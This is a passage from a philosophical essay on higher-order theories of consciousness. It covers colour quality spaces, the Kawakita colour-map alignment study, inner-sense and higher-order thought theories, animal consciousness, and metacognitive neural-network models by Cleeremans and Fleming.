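The spoon is now 2.8 from the moon and 12.6 from last Tuesday, so these three things have exactly the structure of the colour map. The same can be done with any three things. Therefore, if a description gives only a pattern, without specifying which relation has that pattern, we can learn little more from it than how many things there are.

Structuralists can reply that they mean a particular relation. Distances on the map measure how easily someone can tell stimuli apart, and the things at those distances are the states that cause her answers. Pairing a spoon and the moon with colours doesn't turn them into such states. This is a good reply, but it makes the account no longer purely structural, and structuralists have to say which relation they mean. If they mean discriminability, whatever does the discriminating qualifies, including the four invented neurons,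 whether or not it feels like anything. If they mean *felt* resemblance, only experiences qualify, but the account then assumes the feel it was supposed to explain.

A defender of self-monitoring does better to choose the discriminability view, because then the monitor explains whether an experience is felt at all, and the map only has to explain how it feels.

Even this more modest job looks difficult when a creature has only one quality in its experience. One animal might experience only a flash of scarlet whenever light strikes it, and another only a dull ache whenever something presses on it. Each animal's map would be a single point with no distances, so the two maps would be identical. If relations of similarity settle how an experience feels, the flash and the ache must feel the same.

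A structuralist could deny that either animal has a quality, which fits Berger and Brown's holistic reading of Rosenthal. Adding the difference between a stimulus and its absence does not distinguish the animals, because both have it. Adding behaviour distinguishes them only if they behave differently, for example if one approaches and the other withdraws. But the example is less damaging than it looks, because nobody has met an animal like this, and the people who feel sure that the flash and the ache would differ have experienced many colours and pains to compare them with.

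### Aligning people's colour maps without colour names

Experiments can at least test whether two people's maps match. The usual way to compare maps assumes that a red stimulus gives both people corresponding experiences, which the inverted spectrum calls into question. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues (2025) avoided this assumption by removing the labels from the maps and using only the distances within each map to work out which colours corresponded.

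They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, and checked the reports with an online version of the Ishihara test. Participants judged how dissimilar the two colours in a pair were. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, but no participant judged more than 162. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time, built one map for each group, and compared groups that had no members in common. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

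Their method, *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport*, matches a colour in one map with a colour in the other that has similar distances to everything else. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between colours $i$ and $j$ in one map, $E_{kl}$ the distance between $k$ and $l$ in the other, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ the weight given to matching $i$ with $k$, the basic quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-E_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}.$$

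Given two copies of the triangle formed by the three cards, we can score each way of matching their colours by adding up the squared mismatches over the three sides. Matching each colour with itself gives a total of 0, exchanging scarlet with crimson gives about 0.2, and exchanging scarlet with blue gives about 180. With slightly noisy data, the method could easily swap the two reds but would hardly ever match a red with the blue.

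The researchers put the labels back only to score the results. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose correct partner was the best match, or was among the best three or five:

| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51 | 83 | 94 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
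| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

The failure to align the maps of typical and colour-blind groups is surprising. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail, the maps were broadly alike, with a correlation of 0.66 between their distances. But reds and greens lay close together in the colour-blind map and far apart in the typical one, which probably prevented the alignment.

The method usually found nearly the right colour, which suggests that the typical map is lopsided enough to identify most of its regions. If the map had been perfectly symmetrical, the method could not have distinguished the correct match from its mirror image. However, an uneven choice of 93 colours could produce some of the lopsidedness, even if the underlying space were more regular.

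The results are much weaker evidence about individuals. Two large random samples from the same population should have similar averages even if its members differ a lot. The colour-blind groups, for example, aligned well although the severity of red–green deficiency varied within them. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that mapping one person reliably would take more than 4,000 judgments.

Two individuals whose colour maps match perfectly might still differ in how colours feel to them. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary for matching experience but not sufficient. They found that large language models can produce a colour map that aligns with that of people with typical vision, but they decline to conclude that the models have experiences like ours. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, criticises the inference from the same structure to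 the same colours. This is a fair objection to the press coverage, but Kawakita and colleagues do not make that inference. Their method is more informative when maps do not match. If similarities are part of how colours feel, then a person who finds red and green alike does not experience both of them as a person with typical vision does.

That inference requires the judgments to reflect experience, and they may partly reflect knowledge of colour words and concepts. The alignment used no colour names, but the people who made the judgments knew them. A study of children by Moriguchi and colleagues offers some reassurance. The structure of colour judgments stayed consistent across ages, even though children's understanding and use of colour names changes a lot (Kyoto University, *Do you see what I see?*, 2025). In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) reply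 that the small age differences it found could come from noisier answers by younger children, and that it is unclear what, if anything, the judgments reveal about the qualities of experience.

The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni worries instead that the ratings may measure memory rather than direct experience. According to Infobae, her team used masking to compare colours that participants consciously detected with colours they did not. The detected colours formed a coherent structure and the undetected ones a chaotic one, and her colleague Zefan Zheng suggests that only conscious perception produces meaningful maps. That would count against Rosenthal's view that the same map covers felt and unfelt qualities. But people asked to rate the similarity of colours they think they did not see may guess, and masking may also weaken the signal. Forced choices between barely different colours, which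 Rosenthal prefers to similarity ratings, would be a fairer test of his view.

### Rosenthal's reply to undetectable inversion

Rosenthal argues that undetectable inversion seems possible only to someone who mistakenly assumes that first-person access, a person's own awareness of her mental qualities, is the sole way of knowing them. But people often learn about one another's qualities by observation, as when they see from a friend's behaviour that she is in pain. If mental qualities have reliable ties to stimuli and behaviour, an inversion would disturb those ties and an observer could detect it.

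He adds that no known sense has a quality space with an axis of symmetry, and claims that a creature with one could not distinguish the stimuli on one side of the axis from those on the other. The second claim seems wrong. If scarlet and crimson were both 12.5 units from blue, the map would be symmetrical, but the two reds would still be 2.8 units apart, and an observer could usually tell which was which.

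His main argument does not need that claim. On his definition of mental qualities, two people with exactly the same powers of discrimination have the same qualities, which rules out replacements as well as exchanges. Palmer could accept the definition and say that it leaves out the feel, which might still differ between the two people. Rosenthal would answer that the awareness that makes a quality felt presents it only by its relative location, so there is no further feel to leave out. As evidence, he points out that people can easily distinguish two very close hues side by side but may fail when they see one after the other, as one would expect if awareness worked by comparison. Yet the same would happen if they had a fuller awareness of each hue but forgot the exact shade of the first before the second appeared.

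Rosenthal is right that an undetectable inversion being easy to imagine does not prove that one is possible. But if two people's experiences were related in all the same ways and still felt different, third-person methods would not detect the difference, so their failure to find one is not evidence that relations fully settle how an experience feels.

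## What kind of monitor: inner sense, thoughts, or states that represent themselves

Rosenthal's answer to Palmer depends on the claim that awareness presents a quality only by its relative location. Whether this is plausible depends on the kind of monitor involved. An inner scanner might copy every detail of a response, while a thought can only describe it. Some theorists posit no separate monitor and hold that the perception of the scarlet card represents both the card and itself.

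### Inner sense

Inner-sense theorists model the monitor on perception. The eyes take in light from the card and the visual system produces a perception of scarlet. A further mechanism then takes in that perception and produces a perception of it. Armstrong revived this idea of Locke's. Closer to Truth's *Armstrong's Higher-Order Perception Theory* explains that, because he was a materialist, he took this scanning to be one brain process representing another.

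Pain and internal touch represent the body, so they are first-order and do not count as inner senses here, though the name may suggest otherwise. A pain would hurt only once inner sense had scanned it.

In the standard version, which Lycan used to defend, the scanner's output is as fine-grained as the perception it scans. If the perception represents a shade of scarlet more exactly than any word could, the scanner produces a state with the content "seems scarlet" that represents the shade just as exactly. When a blindsight patient correctly guesses "X", the visual system has represented an X but the scanner has not scanned that representation. Armstrong's version was less like eyesight. According to Stoljar, he analysed perception as acquiring beliefs about one's surroundings, so inner perception is a way of acquiring beliefs about one's mind.

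A fine-grained scanner suits the character question well. In the four-neuron example, it would take in the pattern (8, 4, 0, 0) for scarlet and (6, 6, 0, 0) for crimson, and produce a pattern of its own for each. If its patterns kept the same distances, the scanner would have a copy of the map, and the person could feel the difference between the two reds without having a concept of crimson. But the copy explains only why felt differences match visual ones, and it doesn't explain how scarlet feels unless the original map does.

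Dretske and Güven Güzeldere objected that using an inner sense doesn't feel like anything, though one might expect it to, as seeing and hearing do. Someone who concentrates on her experience of a red rose only attends more closely to the redness of the rose, which philosophers call the *transparency* of experience. Inner-sense theorists reply that the objection wrongly assumes that seeing has a feel before anything scans it. On their view, scanning makes seeing the rose feel like something, and the scanner's output would have a feel only if it were scanned in turn. The reply is consistent, but it makes inner sense seem less like a sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that no obvious organ does the scanning. Lycan conceded these differences and argued that other considerations outweighed them.

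Peter Carruthers raised a different problem in 2000, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A scanner is a physical device, so it can detect only the brain events that realise an experience, not the experience as such. From those events it must construct a representation of the experience in all its detail, much as the visual system constructs a scene from reflected light. The scanner would therefore need to be almost as complex as the visual system, and something that complex is unlikely to have evolved without a use. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers argues that every proposed use, such as helping our ancestors to predict and manipulate one another, either does not require an inner sense or presupposes the ability to *think* about mental states.

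The comparison with vision probably exaggerates how much processing the scanner would need. The visual system has to work out colours and shapes from ambiguous light, whereas the scanner would receive the results, and copying four numbers is much easier than computing them. But a copy of the pattern for scarlet is not necessarily a representation of an *experience* of scarlet. The visual system copies patterns from one area to another, presumably without representing any experiences, so inner-sense theorists need to explain what makes the scanner's copy different.

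Lycan no longer holds the theory. He and Sauret now appeal to a kind of attention that selects a perception without representing it, and they cite Jesse Prinz's view that attention connects perceptions with working memory, the short-term store for information in use. If they are right, the monitor has no content of its own, and everything about how seeing scarlet feels has to come from the perception.

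### Thoughts about one's own perceptions

Rosenthal replaces the scanner with a thought. The perception of the card causes the thought "I am seeing scarlet", and having this thought makes the person conscious of seeing scarlet. She must actually be having the thought at the time, and it must assert its content. Berger and Brown explain that merely wondering whether she is seeing scarlet would not be enough. The awareness must seem direct to her, but Rosenthal allows unconscious inference to produce the thought. Someone might unconsciously notice her own smile and the spring in her step, unconsciously conclude that she is cheerful, and so come to feel cheerful.

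On this theory, how an experience feels depends on how the thought describes it. The thought "I see crimson" gives a different experience from "I see red", even if the visual state is the same. Two people whose visual systems respond identically to the crimson card could therefore differ in how it looks to them. This is a stronger answer to the character question than the scanner's copy, because even though the map determines which qualities a visual state has, which differences between those qualities the person feels depends on the thought.

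It also creates a difficulty, since people can see many more shades than they have concepts for. Rosenthal's idea that awareness works by comparison may help, because a thought like "slightly yellower than that one" can pick out a shade that has no name. This works best when other shades are in view or fresh in memory, and less well when a single unfamiliar colour fills the visual field.

Rosenthal avoids the regress of monitors by holding that the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. He also has an independent reason for believing in such thoughts. When someone introspects, she has a conscious thought about her perception, and when a perception is unconscious, she has no thought about it. Ordinary conscious seeing falls between these cases, where an unconscious thought would fit. If she then begins to introspect, a further unconscious thought makes the original one conscious, and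 the series stops there. This shows that the theory is coherent, but it is weaker evidence that the thoughts exist, because attention to the perception would also fall between having no thought about it and having a conscious one.

Dretske tried to show that people can have conscious experiences without being aware of them. In his example, you carefully examine two pictures of spots that are identical except that one has an extra spot. You look at every spot in both pictures but don't notice that the pictures differ. Dretske concludes that you consciously experienced the extra spot without being aware that you did. William Seager, Byrne and Rosenthal all reply that you can be aware of seeing the spot without being aware of it *as the difference* between the pictures. To be aware of seeing it, you need only think that you are seeing a spot there, not that the other picture lacks one.

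The reply is convincing, but it requires a thought that covers the extra spot and presumably all the others. This worsens another problem. Someone looking down on a city from a high window seems to be conscious of trees, roads, buildings, moving cars and the colours of the sky all at once, so Rosenthal's theory seems to require either a huge number of simultaneous thoughts or a few enormously complicated ones. Carruthers argues that this would take up far too much of the brain for no clear benefit.

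The best response may be to deny that experience is so rich. Daniel Dennett holds that the brain processes many fragments of perception in parallel and never assembles them into a complete picture. On a higher-order version of this view, a fragment becomes conscious when something prompts a thought about it. The city seems fully detailed because the viewer finds detail wherever she directs her attention. Experiments on *change blindness*, in which people miss substantial changes to an image they are looking at, seem to support this, but a defender who has just answered Dretske should be careful with them. If you can consciously see the extra spot without noticing that the pictures differ, you can also consciously see an object before and after it changes without noticing the change. *Inattentional blindness*, in which people overlook an object altogether, is better evidence that experience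 is sparse. Even then, someone can attend at one moment to something very complex, such as the colours and textures of a Van Gogh painting, and she would need thoughts that captured all of it.

Carruthers also argues that thoughts alone would leave people judging their experiences blindly. When someone thinks "here is that experience again", she seems to rely on an awareness of the experience, just as she relies on seeing the card when she judges it to be scarlet. On Rosenthal's theory, the perception causes the thought, but no perception-like awareness of the perception guides it. Rosenthal could reply that the judgment only has to *seem* to rest on such an awareness. That would explain the impression, but it would also mean that people are wrong about how they know their own experiences.

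### What wine-tasting shows

Rosenthal points to cases in which new concepts change an experience to make it less mysterious that a thought could "light up" a perception. A wine can taste quite different after a course in wine-tasting, and someone who studies classical music may begin to hear the oboes and clarinets as separate sounds. He argues that if learning new concepts for our experiences can change how they feel, then it is plausible that thoughts about our experiences are what make them feel like anything at all.

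The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the new concepts describe the wine and the music, not experiences of them. *Oaky* and *tanniny* are concepts of properties of a wine, and *oboe* is a concept of a kind of sound. First-order concepts can change perception without any monitoring, as when a drawing looks like a duck until the viewer thinks of it as a rabbit. Training may therefore change only the taster's first-order map, by reorganising the similarities among her perceptions.

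Testing whether students can tell similar wines apart before and after the course could help to decide between these explanations. If they can afterwards distinguish wines that they couldn't before, the course has probably changed the map, and the change in taste needs no higher-order explanation. If their ability to distinguish wines stays the same but the wines taste different to them, Rosenthal's explanation becomes more attractive. Even that result would not settle the matter, since first-order concepts might change how a wine tastes without making anyone better at telling wines apart.

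Rosenthal's argument also moves from what an experience feels like to whether it feels like anything. The wine had a taste before the course, so the new concepts changed a taste that was already there. It doesn't follow that the wine would have tasted of nothing if the drinker had had no thoughts about tasting it.

### Perceptions that are available to mind-reading

Carruthers once tried to avoid the need for so many thoughts by requiring only that they be possible. On his *dispositional* theory, perceptions enter a short-term memory store that is open to the brain's *mind-reading* system, which people use to attribute perceptions, beliefs and desires to themselves and others. The perception of scarlet is conscious if it can cause the thought "I am seeing scarlet", whether or not it does. The person at the high window can then be conscious of the whole city without having any thoughts about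 seeing it.

Carruthers explained how a mere possibility could make a difference to feel by relying on *consumer semantics*, the view that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it. On *input semantics*, by contrast, a state represents whatever it carries information about, or whatever normally causes it. In the earlier example, a system that plans actions can use the pattern (8, 4, 0, 0) to pick up the scarlet card, so the pattern represents scarlet. The mind-reading system can use the same pattern to judge that something looks scarlet to the person. According to Carruthers, this gives the pattern a second content, "seems scarlet", which is as fine-grained as the first. On this account, the monitor changes what the perception represents simply by being able to use it, without producing a new representation.

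Devices for blind people offer some independent support for consumer semantics. One that Paul Bach-y-Rita described turns a video camera's output into patterns of touch on the wearer's back or tongue. At first the wearer feels only a gentle tickling. After she has controlled the camera herself for a while, she begins to perceive objects in space, such as a ball coming towards her. The camera sends the same kind of signal as before, but the systems that plan and control her actions now use it differently.

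The example makes it plausible that use affects content. But the old content is about the skin and the new content is about the ball, so both are first-order, and the example gives little reason to think that use by a mind-reading system would make a perception represent itself. An input theorist could also point out that controlling the camera gives the wearer new information, because she can learn how the touches change as she moves it.

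The dispositional theory explains why the visual information that guides D.F.'s hand has no feel, since it never reaches the mind-reading system. It can also easily explain why that system evolved access to perceptions, since mind-reading is useful in social life and needs such access. On this theory, how a perception feels depends on the first-order map, because the second content takes all its detail from the first. Scarlet seems scarlet because the perception represents scarlet, and the monitor determines only whether the perception feels like anything.

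Rosenthal objects that being *disposed* to have a thought about something makes a person only potentially aware of it. One possible reply is that there is a sense of "aware" that requires only a disposition. In an example of Dennett's, people know that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, even if they have never considered the matter, because they would agree at once if asked. But this knowledge doesn't feel like anything until they think of it, so it is a poor model for the awareness that is supposed to make scarlet look the way it does.

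David Jehle and Kriegel object that Carruthers, like the first-order theorists he criticised, distinguishes felt from unfelt perceptions by their functional roles. Carruthers can reply that the second content makes a perception felt, and that availability matters only because it creates that content. But Byrne described a hypothetical brain with an extra mind-reading system that monitors the signals guiding the hand, where the person cannot report anything the system registers. Those signals would have both contents, so on this view they ought to be felt.

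Carruthers accepted that such unreportable feelings were logically possible. He thought they never occur, because the capacity for higher-order thought has probably evolved only once, in the line that led to great apes and humans. But he had criticised first-order theorists for allowing feelings that a person cannot become aware of. His answer to Byrne makes the felt quality depend on awareness by a system inside the person, not necessarily by the person herself, and so loses much of the appeal of the transitivity principle.

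Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories. In 2017 he replied to his own main arguments against first-order theories and concluded that explaining the difference between conscious and unconscious perception requires nothing higher-order. He still prefers the dispositional theory to Rosenthal's. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the dispositional theory already left the character of experience to first-order perception. He gave up the claim that a perception needs a second content to be felt.

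### States that represent themselves

*Self-representational* theorists object to treating the monitor and the perception as separate states. Drawing on Franz Brentano (1874), they hold that a conscious perception of scarlet represents both the card and itself. Some, such as Carruthers in his dual-content theory, hold that the two representations are identical, so that one perception has both contents. Kriegel thinks such an identity is scientifically mysterious, and prefers to say that the conscious state is a whole with a perception and a higher-order representation as parts.

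Gennaro defends a version of the part–whole view in which Rosenthal's two ingredients, a perception and an unconscious thought about it, are parts of one complex state. It is hard to see how this helps by itself, since a theorist can call any two states one without changing anything in the brain. Kriegel therefore requires a real psychological process to integrate the parts, so that the whole has effects that the two parts would not have had separately. This is an improvement because it gives experimenters something to look for.

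Robert Van Gulick offers another version, in which the brain makes a perception widely available and adds it to a model of the self in its surroundings. The perception of scarlet comes to represent how things seem to someone by becoming part of that model. It isn't entirely clear whether he thinks the conscious state is the perception or the larger state that includes it.

Neither Kriegel nor Van Gulick fully explains why integration should produce a feel, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a possible explanation. Someone who sees the duck–rabbit drawing for the first time may see only curved lines. When her brain matches the lines to its template for a rabbit, the figure acquires a front and a back, and a single perception now represents both the exact shape and a rabbit. Perhaps the brain can apply the concept of *seeing* in the same way, producing a perception that represents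 the lines, the rabbit and the fact that she is seeing something rabbit-like. The analogy explains well how a perception could acquire more complex content, but it helps less in explaining how a perception with no look could acquire one, because the lines already had a look before she saw them as a rabbit.

Kriegel also claims that every conscious experience includes a faint awareness of itself at the edge of attention. Gennaro doubts this, and gives the example of someone absorbed in putting together a bookcase, who does not seem even slightly aware of her own experience. This disagreement is hard to settle because looking for the faint awareness draws attention to the experience and may create the awareness.

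Combining the parts into one state does not guarantee that they agree, since the state could still contain a perception of green and a judgment that one is experiencing yellow. Vincent Picciuto proposed a *quotational* theory in 2011 to prevent such mismatches. In the sentence "'Scarlet' has seven letters", the quotation marks refer to a word by including it. Picciuto suggests that the mind similarly refers to a perception by placing it inside the concept of an experience. The content is something like "experience: ___", with the perception of scarlet itself filling the blank. Because the higher-order part does not describe the colour, it cannot get the colour wrong.

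Quotation also solves the problem of unnamed shades, because the perception supplies all the detail. Closer to Truth's *Higher-Order* reports that Block draws a similar distinction between theories in which a thought represents the perceived content a second time and theories in which it only points to the perception. Lau sometimes describes the higher-order state as such a pointer.

But a quotation or a pointer presents the response to scarlet without comparing it with other responses, so it does not register where scarlet lies on the map. If the pattern for scarlet determines how scarlet feels, this does not matter, because the monitor only has to explain why the pattern is felt. But if the feel consists in being aware of the pattern's similarities to other patterns, as Rosenthal thinks, a pointer leaves out the part of monitoring that explains why scarlet feels as it does. A monitor that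 registers similarities has to compare patterns, and it can then make the errors that Picciuto's theory avoids.

### Infants and animals

Most people believe that cats, dogs and babies have experiences. Passos-Ferreira (2026) reports in *Infant Consciousness* a widely held view that infants begin with a minimal form of experience, made up of feelings and sensory experiences. If conscious experience requires a thought like "I am seeing scarlet", a baby would need concepts of herself and of seeing before scarlet could look like anything to her. Researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences, so the requirement might exclude nearly all animals.

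The problem affects the theories differently. An inner scanner needs no concepts, and Lycan thought it an advantage of his theory that it allowed consciousness to be widespread among animals. Carruthers replied that we can't assume animals have an inner sense without knowing what it evolved to do. In his own theory, perceptions have a second, non-conceptual content, but only in creatures with a mind-reading system. Kriegel's and Gennaro's part–whole theories seem to require the concept of experience or of seeing. Picciuto's theory seems to require one too, because quotation places the perception inside such a concept.

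Carruthers accepted that his theory restricted felt experience to humans and perhaps the other great apes. He explained the intuition that other animals also have it as a product of imagination. When we imagine being a bat or a cat, we form images that are themselves conscious, and we then assume that the animal's experiences are conscious too. This may explain why people would believe in animal experience even if it did not exist, but it isn't evidence that animals lack experience. The same explanation would also apply to our beliefs about the experiences of other adults, which we imagine too.

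Higher-order theorists sometimes reply that critics confuse introspection, which consists of conscious thoughts about experience, with the unconscious thoughts the theory requires. The distinction matters because a dog could have experiences without ever reflecting on them. But the main difficulty remains, because an unconscious thought about seeing requires the concept of seeing just as much as a conscious one does.

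Gennaro has therefore looked for simpler concepts. In 2004 he suggested that an animal might have the concept of *seeing green* even if it lacks the concept of an *experience* of green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the simplest concept of seeing may not be about the mind. An animal might track where another animal's eyes point and count it as "seeing green" whenever something green is there. A concept of seeing that is about a mental state would be harder to attribute to most species.

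Some evidence suggests that animals have the richer concept. Rhesus monkeys competing for food act as if they know what others can see and hear. If another bird has watched a scrub jay hide food, the jay may return alone and move the food. Gennaro takes such behaviour to show that many animals understand other minds, and he takes animals' memories of particular past events as evidence that they can also represent their own minds. Seacord (2011), in *Animals, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Higher-Order Theories of Mind*, likewise concludes from experiments on mind-reading and metacognition that at least some animals can form higher-order thoughts.

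A jay could behave this way because it has learned that food tends to disappear if another bird was facing it, without having any idea of what the other bird experienced. Carruthers thinks that a first-order explanation like this is almost always available. Even if jays and monkeys do understand seeing, that is not evidence of felt experience in the many animals that show no sign of understanding it.

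Dennett concluded that nonhuman animals probably never have conscious states, and his last published comment on Rosenthal's work challenged higher-order theorists about animals. Rosenthal (2025) replies in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*. He agrees that researchers should develop their best theory of consciousness for humans before applying it to animals, but argues that a higher-order thought theory avoids the difficulties in Dennett's reasoning. Starting with humans is sensible if the resulting theory is well supported in humans, but otherwise its implication that newborn babies have no experience seems a good reason to doubt it.

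Van Gulick replies that the higher-order representation can be *implicit* in how an experience interacts with other mental states and controls behaviour, so an animal needs no explicit concept of experience. This makes it much easier for animals to qualify as having felt experiences, perhaps too easy. Any creature's drinking implicitly represents its thirst, so Van Gulick needs a stricter sense of "implicit" to avoid attributing felt thirst to everything that drinks.

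An earlier proposal by Gennaro, from 1996, is closer to the idea of a monitor that registers similarities. He suggested that an animal could think "this is different from that", where "this" is its experience of red and "that" its experience of green. A brain might compare its own response patterns in this way without any concept of experience. But it is hard to say what makes this a comparison between experiences, since the same thought could just as well be about a red berry and a green leaf.

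## Models of a brain that learns the pattern of its own responses

A brain might compare its own responses without thinking about them. Over years of seeing, it could learn which of its response patterns are alike, much as it learns to balance a bicycle, and apply what it learned to each new response. Several researchers have built or sketched models of such a brain. Some track how trustworthy a response is, and others track what it resembles.

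### Reliability and location

In the earlier example of four invented neurons, the pattern for scarlet is (8, 4, 0, 0). A monitor could track how *reliable* this signal is, meaning how likely it is to come from something in view. Or it could track the signal's *location* in the quality space, near crimson and far from blue.

A monitor can easily track reliability without tracking location, or the reverse. Suppose it adds up the activity of the four neurons and treats a high total as the sign of a real card. Scarlet, crimson (6 + 6) and blue (4 + 8) all total 12, so the monitor's output is the same for all three. A monitor that registers only the proportions among the neurons separates the three cards, but its output is the same for (8, 4, 0, 0) as for (2, 1, 0, 0), which may be just noise. Tracking reliability might help answer the presence question, and tracking location might help with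 the character question.

### A network that bets on another network

An artificial neural network can learn things it cannot use outside its task. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one Italian and one English. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Maria" and "wife", the network had to name the other person in that relationship, Roberto. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. Yet after training, some of the *hidden units*, which lie between input and output, responded to nationality.

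In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) say that such a network is sensitive to nationality but knows nothing about it. They borrow Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge *in* a system and knowledge *for* the system. As a remedy, they propose a second network that takes the first one's hidden activity as input.

In their first simulation, the lower network names digits. It has 20 input units for the shape of the digit, five hidden units and ten output units, one for each possible answer. After each digit, the program copies the five hidden activities to the second network, which has to reproduce the state of all 35 units of the first. The second network sends nothing back, so it doesn't influence the answers.

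Cleeremans and colleagues measured each network's error as a fraction of its error before training. By this measure, the naming network improved faster at first, but after 50 to 100 passes through the ten digits, the second network had the smaller error. Its lead then gradually shrank. Cleeremans and colleagues infer that hidden patterns can become stable enough for another network to use before the naming network can name digits well. However, the second network's lead means that it had improved more, not that its output was more accurate.

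This second network tracks location to some extent, since it can't reproduce the patterns for 3 and 8 without keeping them apart. But it shares the inner-sense scanner's weakness, because it can copy both patterns without comparing them. The simulation did not measure whether similar digits produced similar patterns in the second network.

The other simulation, which is about reliability, imitates *post-decision wagering*, in which people bet high or low on an answer they have just given. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey had proposed this as a measure of awareness, reasoning that people should bet high when they consciously know why they are right. The first network has 7 input units for digits like those on a digital watch, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Its hidden units feed another 100 hidden units in the second network, which feed two output units, one for a high bet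 and one for a low bet. Training pushes the second network towards a high bet when the first has named the digit correctly and a low bet when it hasn't.

The bets became worse over the first 40 of 200 passes and then improved. Early on, the first network was nearly always wrong, and the second mostly bet low. By the fortieth pass the first network was right about half the time, so always betting high or always betting low would have been wrong about half the time. Later the first network was usually right, and the second mostly bet high.

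A second network that had learned only the first network's overall success rate could get much the same betting results. If the first network is right 10 per cent of the time, always betting low is correct 90 per cent of the time, and always betting high does equally well once the first network is right 90 per cent of the time. To establish that the second network responds to individual patterns, the researchers would need to show that it bets high more often on right answers than on wrong ones at the same stage of training.

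In *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009) give figures that allow this check. They simulated Persaud's experiment with GY, a blindsight patient who located stimuli and bet on his answers. Here the first network has to reproduce its input as its output. A layer of *comparators* subtracts each output from the corresponding input, and the second network uses the differences to bet. A large difference suggests that the first network has not recognised the pattern. The researchers trained 15 networks and tested them with clear and degraded patterns.

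The networks were right on about 80 per cent of trials with clear patterns and 79 per cent with degraded ones. But they placed the better bet on 66 per cent of the clear trials and only 49 per cent of the degraded ones. Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the simulation closely matches GY's results.

The percentage of good bets mixes two things, though, just as the percentage of "seen" answers does in the criterion problem. A network might bet badly because it can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or because it bets low too often. We can tell these apart by counting a high bet on a right answer as a hit and a high bet on a wrong answer as a false alarm, and then calculating $d'$ for the bets. The published percentages give roughly the following values:

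| | High bets on right answers (%) | High bets on wrong answers (%) | $d'$ of the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 16 | 23 | −0.2 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Networks, degraded patterns | 37 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Networks, clear patterns | 63 | 23 | 1.1 |

Degrading the patterns made the networks bet low more often, but hardly affected how well their bets separated right answers from wrong ones. The simulation therefore reproduces a fall in good bets but misses the most telling feature of the patient's behaviour, which is that GY's bets on faint stimuli did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. GY looks more like a system whose monitor no longer has access to the response. Pasquali and colleagues considered simulating that by cutting the connections between the two networks, but decided against it because the result would have been obvious.

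They also trained networks to classify strings of letters that follow hidden rules. After long training, the networks classified 98 per cent of the strings correctly and placed the better bet on 65 per cent of trials. The researchers count this betting as a success because it is above chance, but always betting high would have placed the better bet on 98 per cent of trials.

A third simulation, of a card game with four decks, fits the human data better. People usually learn to pick the good decks well before they bet sensibly on their choices, but the delay shrinks if the experimenter asks them specific questions about what each deck pays. The simulation showed the same delay when the second network learned slowly, and almost no delay when it learned fast. Pasquali and colleagues do not claim that any of these networks is aware.

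Cleeremans and colleagues' theory of consciousness, the *radical plasticity thesis*, requires more than the simulations contain. It holds that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2019) later restated the thesis. According to the 2007 paper, this learning adds information to the response to scarlet: how similar it is to the responses that other stimuli cause, how it compares with earlier responses to scarlet, and which other parts of the brain are active at the same time. Cleeremans and colleagues say that this knowledge gives an experience its qualitative character. But a network can learn to bet well by tracking only how reliable its responses are.

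*Meta-representations as representations of processes* proposes a monitor that tracks location in a more abstract space. The paper treats each specialised network in the brain as a function from sensory data to internal states, and gives each function a position, much as language software places words with related meanings close together. A monitor could then compare vision with hearing as ways of processing, without comparing a particular colour with a particular tone. This might help with a gap in Rosenthal's method, because no chain of just noticeable differences leads from scarlet to middle C. But scarlet and blue go through the same visual network, so its position cannot explain why they look different.

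### One inference in Fleming's model

In *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2020), the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming describes a reliability monitor more exactly. He asks how a person decides whether to say "I am aware of it" or "I am not". His model has three levels. The lowest, $x$, is sensory activity. The middle level, $W$, represents what is there, such as a scarlet card, a blue card or nothing. The top level, $A$, represents only whether anything is present.

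The levels form a *generative model*, which means that each one predicts the level below. If something is present, it may be scarlet or blue, and each colour predicts certain sensory activity. Perception runs in the opposite direction, from the activity to its probable cause, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(A\mid x)\propto P(A)\sum_W P(W\mid A)\,P(x\mid W).$$

"Present" covers vastly more possible sights than "absent", which covers very few. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* illustrates this by noting that being aware of an apple is quite unlike being aware of a hammer, but being unaware of an apple is much like being unaware of a hammer.

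Fleming's example uses striped patches that tilt left or right, but his numbers also work for scarlet and blue cards. Suppose one sensory channel responds most to scarlet and another to blue. Their average activity is (1.5, 0.5) for a scarlet card, (0.5, 1.5) for a blue card and (0.5, 0.5) for no card. Each channel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The system starts with a 50 per cent probability that a card is present, split equally between scarlet and blue.

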